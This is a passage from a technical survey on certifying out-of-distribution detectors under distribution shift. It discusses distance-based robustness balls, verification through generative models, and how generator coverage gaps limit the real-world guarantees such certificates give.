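Weber and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both certify classifiers, and applying their results to outlier detectors is an inference. Both theorems apply directly to detectors because they hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as an indicator that is 1 when the detector misses an outlier. The 87.1% does not carry over, so someone would have to measure a detector's performance with the randomisation in place, on both in-distribution inputs and outliers, and set the threshold accordingly. If a detector that looks at one random channel rejected 90% of a set of outliers, it would also reject 90% of them after any colour shift.

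No paper up to 2026 appears to report a certificate for an outlier detector that holds for all distributions near a sampled one. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes finding a principled way to analyse distributional robustness as an open problem. In *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) use the Wasserstein distance to derive guarantees for a statistical test that identifies outliers, but these guarantees do not cover a detector's performance over a ball of distributions.

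The closest application is a training method. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) train a detector on the worst distribution in a $W_1$ ball around a set of training outliers. Searching over all distributions directly is impossible, but a duality theorem lets them search instead for a change to each outlier that raises the detector's loss, with a penalty for the size of the change. They apply these changes to the network's internal features rather than to the pixels.

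With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and the threshold set to accept 95% of it, the resulting detector accepted 29.68% of test outliers on average, compared with 43.14% for Outlier Exposure. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 2.68% and 4.67%. This is good evidence that a Wasserstein ball is useful for training, though it doesn't certify the finished detector. The search for the worst distribution takes ten gradient steps, so it may miss the true maximum. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss for real outliers, which includes the term

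$$L\max\{W-\rho,\,0\}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $W$ is the unknown distance between the training outliers and the real ones. A larger $\rho$ shrinks this term but makes the worst case inside the ball harder to learn. They chose $\rho=10$ for both tasks by trying five values between 0.01 and 100 on validation data. This is a sensible way to tune a training method, but it provides no evidence that the real outliers lie within the radius.

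### When the real outliers are unlike the sample

If the real outliers are all of a new kind, they may share no inputs with the sampled distribution. The total variation and Hellinger distances are then both 1, and the certified detection rate is zero. Total variation and Hellinger balls can include distributions with a limited share of new inputs, as in the earlier example with 5% of a new kind. Wang and colleagues say that balls based on $f$-divergences, a class that includes both distances, contain only distributions on the inputs already in the sample, but of these three measures that is true only of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

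A vacuous bound is correct here because measurements on the sample don't limit the detector's error elsewhere. *RODEO* (2025) gives an example in which the in-distribution is concentrated around zero and the training outliers around a point on one side. The best detector for these data draws a boundary between the two groups. It then accepts every outlier at the same distance on the opposite side, for an overall error of 50%, which tests on outliers like those in training would not reveal.

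The Hellinger distance can also be close to 1 for a harmless change. Weber and colleagues note that it equals $\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}$ when a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction moves by a vector $\delta$. Suppose a camera repeatedly photographs one outlier at CIFAR size, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04 in each of the 3,072 values. Brightening every value by 0.01 moves the distribution by 13.9 standard deviations in total, so the squared distance is $1-e^{-24}$ and the certificate gives no useful guarantee.

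The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem when the distance between two inputs is the Euclidean distance between their pixels. Brightening every value by 0.05 moves a CIFAR-size image by 2.77. For Gaussian pixel noise with $\sigma=0.5$, which is strong, $\psi(2.77)$ is 0.994, so the certificate allows the detection rate to fall by 99 percentage points. A distance based on brightness or colour avoids this, but it is infinite between any two pictures that the chosen transformation cannot turn into each other, so the certificate does not cover new images, such as a photo of a different cat.

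Distances between the network's features or scores may be smaller, because processing two distributions in the same way never increases their total variation or Hellinger distance. But a limit on these distances is an assumption about how the network responds to new outliers, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish. Small changes in feature space can also greatly reduce detection. In one test in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moving every outlier a quarter of the way towards its nearest in-distribution neighbour lowered the detection rate from 61.5% to 21.6%. Any valid certificate for a ball that includes this change would have to allow for that drop.

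### When a user can justify a radius

The distance to future outliers cannot be measured in advance, and it is hard to estimate even from examples of them. Weber and colleagues call estimating Hellinger distances from data largely an open problem. A finite sample cannot replace its underlying distribution in the calculation, because the Hellinger distance between a finite set of points and any continuous distribution is 1.

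However, new data can show that a radius is too small. If 10% of the original outliers and 40% of the new ones are darker than some fixed level, and both samples are large, the total variation distance must be about 0.3 or more, so a stated radius of 0.05 would be too small. But finding no difference in brightness does not show that the distance is small, because another property could differ. If a tester has a large sample of the new outliers, measuring the detection rate on them directly is simpler than using a distance.

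A radius is therefore most useful when something other than a sample limits the change:

- **A limit on new kinds.** A factory's contracts might ensure that at most 2% of foreign objects on a conveyor belt come from a new supplier. If the other objects have the same distribution as before, a detection rate of 97% falls to no less than $0.98\times0.97$, or 95.1%.
- **A limit on a physical change.** A lamp's specification might limit the average colour shift over its lifetime to 0.1, in the units used by Kumar and colleagues. If a detector with randomisation at $\sigma=0.8$ rejects 97% of outliers under a new lamp, it rejects at least 92% on average over the lamp's lifetime, provided nothing else changes.
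- **Known kinds in unknown proportions.** The Hellinger distance follows directly from the old and new proportions, but it is better to measure the detection rate for each kind separately. The lowest of these rates holds for every mixture, without any radius.

Past drift is weaker support for a choice of radius. If the outliers changed little in each of the last five years, a small radius for next year is a reasonable forecast, but the certificate is only as reliable as that forecast. An engineer relying on past drift should report the guarantee for several radii, or the largest radius at which the detection rate is still acceptable. If the detection rate starts at 97% and must stay at or above 90%, the largest radius is a total variation distance of 0.07 or a Hellinger distance of about 0.104.

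A limit on a simple distance cannot describe some expected changes, such as the differences between photographs of different cats. Kumar and colleagues note that fixed distance functions like theirs may not suit more complex changes, such as those in weather patterns or facial expressions.

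## When a generative model has to define the family

No formula describes all the cat photographs a traffic-sign detector might encounter, or all the ways fog can change the view of a road, but engineers can collect examples and train a generator on them. Berrada and colleagues note that a distribution over events may be learnt as well as specified. A trained generator is a fixed function, so the set of pictures it can produce is exactly defined, and a proof can cover it. But nobody has proved that this set contains the outliers a detector will encounter.

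### One proof through two networks

Joined together, a generator $g$ and a detector's score $s$ form one longer network, $s(g(z))$, whose input is the code $z$. For a region $Z$ of codes, a verifier can then try to prove

$$\max_{z\in Z}s(g(z))<\tau.$$

This covers every distribution over codes in the region, including one that always produces the worst code. The verifier can instead take a single distribution over codes and bound the detection rate under it.

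Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the generator computes them from a code $z$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_1=z,\qquad x_2=0.4+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6-z).$$

This function has two linear pieces. Up to $z=0.6$, the first pixel brightens as the second darkens. After that, the second pixel stays at 0.4. The detector scores an image by its average brightness, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and rejects any image that scores below 0.75.

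Interval bound propagation notes that each pixel can reach 1, so it only proves that the score is at most 1. But on each piece the score is a linear function of $z$, so the maximum must occur at $z=0$, $z=0.6$ or $z=1$. The scores there are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and the detector therefore rejects every image that the generator can produce. If the networks are too large for an exact calculation, a verifier can instead split the range of codes and compute interval bounds for each part:

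| Ranges of codes | Highest bound |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 0.6, and 0.6 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.6 to 1 | 0.70 |

At a lower threshold of 0.6, the detector accepts images with codes of 0.8 or above, so the claim about every code is false. If codes are uniformly distributed, the detection rate is 80%. It is at least 60% for any distribution whose density never exceeds twice the uniform density.

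The original bound of 1 comes from an image with both pixels fully bright. The generator never produces this image, so the proof can leave it out, and this exclusion is the only reason the bound drops to 0.7. If real outliers include the image, the detector accepts it even though the proof is correct.

A limit on how quickly the score changes with the code can also prove the same claim. In the example, the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of $z$. After checking 11 codes at intervals of 0.1, an engineer knows that no score in between exceeds $0.7+0.5\times0.05=0.725$. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, compute such limits for real generators, including variational autoencoders. The generator's limit would have to be combined with one for the detector, and checking a grid of codes is practical only when the codes have very few dimensions.

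### Following a line between two faces

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, use a family with one dimension. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and draw a straight line between the two codes. As a code moves along the line, the decoder produces a head that turns from one side to the other. The network under test classifies faces by 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young", so this experiment does not apply the method to outlier detection.

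Many verifiers enclose the possible images in a convex set, which contains the average of any two of its members. For the turning head, the set includes images of two half-transparent faces laid over each other, for which a classifier's output is irrelevant. Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, avoids this by following the line through the layers. Each ReLU can bend the line, so it gradually becomes a chain of short segments. When there are too many segments to store, ApproxLine encloses groups of neighbouring segments in boxes and records how much of the original line each box represents.

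In the two-pixel example with a threshold of 0.6, one box could hold all images with codes up to 0.6. The rest of the line stays exact, so 20% of the line is certainly rejected and 20% certainly accepted. Scores in the box could fall on either side of the threshold, so the proof shows only that the detection rate is between 20% and 80%. Four smaller boxes would be enough to show that it is exactly 80%.

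The bounds were tight on real networks, with a decoder of about 74,000 neurons and an attribute classifier of about 25,000. For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes, Mirman and colleagues determined the share of the line with unchanged attributes to within 0.002 on average, in under 30 seconds. Random sampling often failed to reach the same precision at 99.99% confidence within the 60-second limit, because doing so can take up to about 3.8 million samples.

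For one turning head, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the entire line. For a face that gradually grew a moustache, 30 did, and the attribute "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve and also describes changes in age and hair colour. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies networks along directions in a generator's code space, including ones that change the weather or artistic style. These changes are much larger than a pixel ball allows. But a line has zero volume in a 32-dimensional code space, so a proof for one turning head covers hardly any of the faces the decoder can produce.

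### Learning a change from pairs of pictures

A different way to limit the task is to keep the subject of a picture fixed and learn only how its appearance can change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) on pairs of pictures, one of which is an altered version of the other. Given an original picture $x$ and a code $z$, the CVAE produces an altered version $g(z,x)$. The learned family for that picture is then

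$$\mathcal S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le r\}.$$

They learned one such family from CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, several kinds of blur and JPEG compression. Half the corrupted pictures had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. The whole family had a radius of 28.

Wong and Kolter certified a classifier by applying randomized smoothing to the codes instead of the pixels. The best certified accuracy was 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and zero at 10.2. (Their table gives 86.7% for radius 2.7 at the highest noise level, but this may be a copying error, because it is also the accuracy on clean pictures. The next noise level gives 66.1%.) A radius of 3.9 includes most of the JPEG compression and one kind of blur, but the certificates don't extend to fog, which, like frost and snow, falls outside even a radius of 5.

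Smoothing on codes also raises a practical problem because the certified classifier takes the original picture and a code as input. It adds noise to the code and classifies the resulting pictures. A camera in fog captures only the foggy picture, so someone would have to recover the clear picture and the code from it, and the certificate does not cover errors in that step.

The same paper also considers changes in lighting, which nobody had written as a formula. Its data consist of about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the task is to label the material at each pixel. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting. At a radius that contains half of the lighting changes, the certified share was 12.4%. This is a weak guarantee for an already inaccurate network, but it covers variation found in real photographs.

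### Certificates without sampling

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of CVAE but replaces smoothing with a deterministic proof through the generator and a classifier. The generator's last layer is a particular obstacle because it keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 with sigmoid functions, which verifiers designed for ReLU networks can't represent exactly. A CIFAR-10 generator contains 3,072 of these sigmoids.

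The method first encloses each sigmoid curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds an apparent counterexample, the method checks whether it satisfies the actual sigmoid equations. If it doesn't, the method adds a bound made of two line segments to exclude it, and the verifier runs again. Most of the curves can stay loosely enclosed because their exact shape doesn't matter for the proof. For artificial fog on CIFAR-10, with one pair of networks, this raised the average certified radius from 0.273 to 0.287.

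The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified pictures Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes each.

| Pictures and change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
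| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The radius is measured in standard deviations of the normal distribution that the CVAE assigns to each picture's codes. A ball of radius 0.5 contains at most 38% of that distribution in any number of dimensions, because the first coordinate alone lies within 0.5 standard deviations of its mean only 38% of the time. For a radius of 0.1, the limit is 8%. Even for the 84 pictures that the table shows as certified in fog, each proof covers at most 8% of the generator's distribution of fog.

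The experiments also don't test the main reason for using a generator, which is to model changes that are hard to write as code. Wu and colleagues produced all the changes with existing code, and rotation and brightness have simple formulas. The results show that the proof technique works on small networks, but provide little evidence that a CVAE can represent real fog.

Proofs provided information that ordinary tests missed. Two classifiers trained in different ways had similar accuracy on generated pictures of sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. At radius 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 37.0% of the pictures for one classifier and 73.8% for the other. They conclude that the classifier with the lower share is much less robust. Its share may also be lower because it is harder to verify, since a picture counts as uncertified if verification exceeds the time limit.

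### Later work and the missing detector

Later work has used the approach mainly to test verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues both include a benchmark in which a generator draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for a small range of distances and codes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) again presents generator-based proofs as a deterministic alternative to smoothing.

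No certificate up to 2026 appears to use a diffusion model to define the family. This is difficult because a diffusion model produces an image by denoising it repeatedly, so a proof would have to carry bounds through a large network many times, and bounds usually loosen with every layer.

These proofs cover classifiers of faces, objects and digits, a network that labels materials, and another that estimates distances. None of them covers an out-of-distribution detector either. Yoon and colleagues combined generators with outlier detectors, but they searched for failures and did not provide proofs.

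ProoD would be a natural first candidate, because a verifier would only have to bound the output of its small discriminator over a region of codes. But searches by Yoon and colleagues suggest that a proof for all codes would probably fail, so a useful result would need a smaller region or a detector trained for the purpose.

### Real outliers that the generator never produces

Suppose a detector has a certified detection rate of 99% on a generator's pictures, but 10% of real outliers are of kinds that the generator never produces. If the other 90% have the same distribution as the generated pictures, the guaranteed detection rate is

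$$0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0=0.891,$$

or about 89%. If the proportions among the other 90% differ as well, the guarantee can be lower still, because the missed 1% may be much more common in reality. A proof that the detector rejects every generated picture would avoid this second problem and guarantee 90%.

To measure coverage, an engineer can take real outliers held out of training and search for codes that reproduce them. If the search fails for 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen outliers, the true share of failures is below about 11.7% with 95% confidence. A poor search makes the generator's coverage look worse than it is. For Wong and Kolter's lighting data, the codes proposed by the encoder left an average error of 0.019, and a gradient search reduced it to 0.006.

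But an approximate reproduction can make coverage look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, the average error after such a search was about 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the reproduction is typically off by about 0.07 per pixel, seven times the usual radius of a point-wise certificate, so a certificate for the reproduction does not cover the real picture. To cover the real picture, the proof would have to include a ball around every generated picture, with a radius at least as large as the reproduction error, and existing detectors are unlikely to pass.

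Wong and Kolter also prove that a well-trained CVAE has good coverage. If the CVAE encodes an altered picture and reproduces it with average squared error $E$, then some code within a stated radius gives an error of at most $E/(1-\alpha)$, where a smaller $\alpha$ requires a larger radius. Engineers can measure $E$, but the bound is too large to be useful for changes that the CVAE reproduces poorly.

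Sampling from the original collection cannot reveal kinds of outlier that the collection lacks. Wong and Kolter's results on other corruptions suggest how much this could matter. At the highest noise level, their smoothed classifier was 84.7% accurate on the 12 corruptions used to train the generator but only 65.0% accurate on three others. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy rather than the generator's coverage, but a certificate for the learned family would not have covered the drop.

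### Generated pictures that belong to the in-distribution

A generator can also produce pictures that the detector should accept. Yoon and colleagues write that choosing the generator carefully can ensure that every picture is an outlier. This would be difficult for a traffic-sign detector and a generator trained on street scenes, because streets contain traffic signs.

If 3% of the generated pictures are ordinary inliers and the detector accepts 95% of inliers, its detection rate on the family can't exceed 97.15%. A detector with a certified rate of 99% would have to reject at least two-thirds of those inliers, so it would be worse despite its higher certified rate. The risk of getting such a detector is greatest if engineers train it to pass the proof.

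People can check whether the generator produces traffic signs by labelling randomly generated pictures, but the result applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. If the claim covers every code, a random sample can miss a few codes that produce perfect traffic signs. Labelling the pictures with the highest scores is more likely to find these, provided the detector recognises inliers well. People may also disagree about borderline cases, such as a sign too small to read, so the specification has to define how the detector should treat them.

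### Unrealistic pictures

A proof that covers every code must also cover codes that produce unrealistic pictures. Those pictures make the proof harder, but it remains sound for realistic ones. An engineer may have to give up a useful certificate because the detector accepts a picture that no camera would record.

Unrealistic pictures can make a certified detection rate misleading by hiding failures on realistic ones. Suppose the detector misses at most 1% of all generated pictures, but 90% of them are noise that it easily rejects. All the misses could be among the remaining 10%, so the detector could miss up to 10% of the realistic pictures. If only 20% were noise, it could miss at most 1.25% of the realistic pictures.

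Showing people random pictures as a test may miss the worst cases, which can lie at codes that random sampling rarely reaches. For example, when Wong and Kolter searched the whole radius of their lighting family for failures, the pictures began to contain dark shadows that hid the objects. Whether such a picture is unrealistic or just badly lit is a matter of judgement. A smaller radius would exclude it, but would also exclude some real lighting changes.

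Another network can also judge realism. In the vehicle benchmark, the network that estimates distance also produces a real-or-fake score. The specification covers only the distance, though a verifier could in principle also require a minimum realism score. Such a score is useful for finding obvious faults, but a proof about it would show only how a trained network scores an input, not whether the input is realistic.

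*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) verifies the generator itself by checking whether small changes to a code keep the decoder's picture close to the original handwritten digit. For changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations, the share of pictures proved robust nearly matched the upper bound set by an attack. Such a proof can rule out sudden distortions near a known picture, but it doesn't show that codes farther away produce realistic digits.

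### Blind spots in both networks

The calculation with 10% of outliers missing from the generator allowed for the worst case, where the detector misses all of them. If the two networks' errors were independent, the detector would probably miss only about 1% of them, as it does with other outliers. But the errors may be related, because both networks may have learned from the same pictures. If a collection of cat pictures contains only daytime photographs, the generator may never produce a cat at night, and a detector trained on the same collection may never have learned to reject one.

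A proof can also be circular if the generator and classifier share training data. Mirman and colleagues point out that their method can test a classifier with a trusted generator, test a generator with a trusted classifier, or check that the two agree when neither is trusted. They trained their autoencoders and attribute classifier on the same collection of celebrity photographs. If both had learned that bald people are usually men, checking that they agree would not reveal the error.

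To look for common blind spots, an engineer needs outliers from an independent source, such as another camera, season or country. The engineer can then compare the detector's miss rate on outliers that the generator reproduces with its miss rate on those it does not. If the generator fails on 10% of the new pictures and the detector misses 40% of these but only 1% of the rest, the overall miss rate is

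$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.4=4.9\%.$$

The miss rate measured on held-out pictures from the original collection could still be 1%, with almost complete coverage. The new source helps only if it contains what the original lacked. If both collections exclude night-time pictures, comparing them will not reveal that gap.

### Formulas and simulators

When a change has a known formula, the formula usually defines the family better than a generator does. Wong and Kolter tested their method on rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, where the correct family is known. The learned family had a measurable reproduction error, and they note that an exact definition is always better than a learned approximation. An engineer can also interpret a formula's parameters. For example, it is easy to compare a rotation limit of 10 degrees with how a camera is mounted, but hard to do the same with a limit of 0.5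 standard deviations on a latent code.

A simulator extends this advantage to scenes too complicated for a single formula. It can place a known object on a known road and vary the visibility, the position of the sun and the amount of rain. An engineer can see which objects and kinds of weather are missing and add them. Simulated fog may still differ from real fog, however. Simulators also usually contain rendering software that neural-network verifiers can't analyse, so sampling and search are the practical options for most of them.

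A small generator trained to imitate the simulator can be used in a proof. This brings back reproduction errors, but they are easier to measure because the simulator can produce as many new pairs of pictures as needed. Measuring the difference between the simulator and the real world still requires real photographs.

### Whether a conditional certificate is worth having

A certificate through a generator applies to real outliers only if the generator represents them well. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and point out that mismatches between specification and reality are common in formal verification and often unavoidable. An ordinary test set involves a similar assumption, which most evaluations leave unstated. A detection rate on 10,000 collected photographs is useful only if future outliers resemble them. With a generator, others can examine the assumption, measure its errors and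 substitute a better generator.

When a proof fails, Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting each counterexample to decide whether the tested network or the generator is at fault. Developers can then retrain a faulty network or collect more data for a faulty generator. Wu and colleagues also want people to check the learned changes repeatedly, much as industrial verification teams revise their specifications with product teams.

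The main objection is that using a generator makes the uncertain step harder to inspect. Unlike a limit on sensor noise, the limits of a generator's family depend on all of its weights, and no one can tell from the weights that the family lacks cats at night. If a figure such as 99% comes from a difficult proof, readers may also trust it more than the generator warrants. The warning by Berrada and colleagues about wrong models of uncertainty applies here too.

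Better generators weaken this objection, but they help tests more than proofs. A search like Yoon and colleagues' needs only pictures and scores, so it can use a new generator as soon as one is available. A proof also requires a verifier to analyse the generator itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only classifiers smaller than popular ones, and including the generator makes the problem larger. The most realistic generators will therefore probably be the last that verifiers can handle, and a certificate may have to rely on one that is visibly worse than the best available.

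Engineers often don't need a proof. If the family contains only the generator's ordinary distribution of codes, independent random pictures from the generator are enough to bound the miss rate, even when the generator is a diffusion model. A proof through both networks is worthwhile when the claim has to hold for every code in a region, or for distributions concentrated on rare codes. Even then, if the generator misses 10% of real outliers, raising the certified rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the real guarantee only from 89.1% to 89.9%. Halving the missing share while keeping the certified rate at 99% raises it to about 94%.
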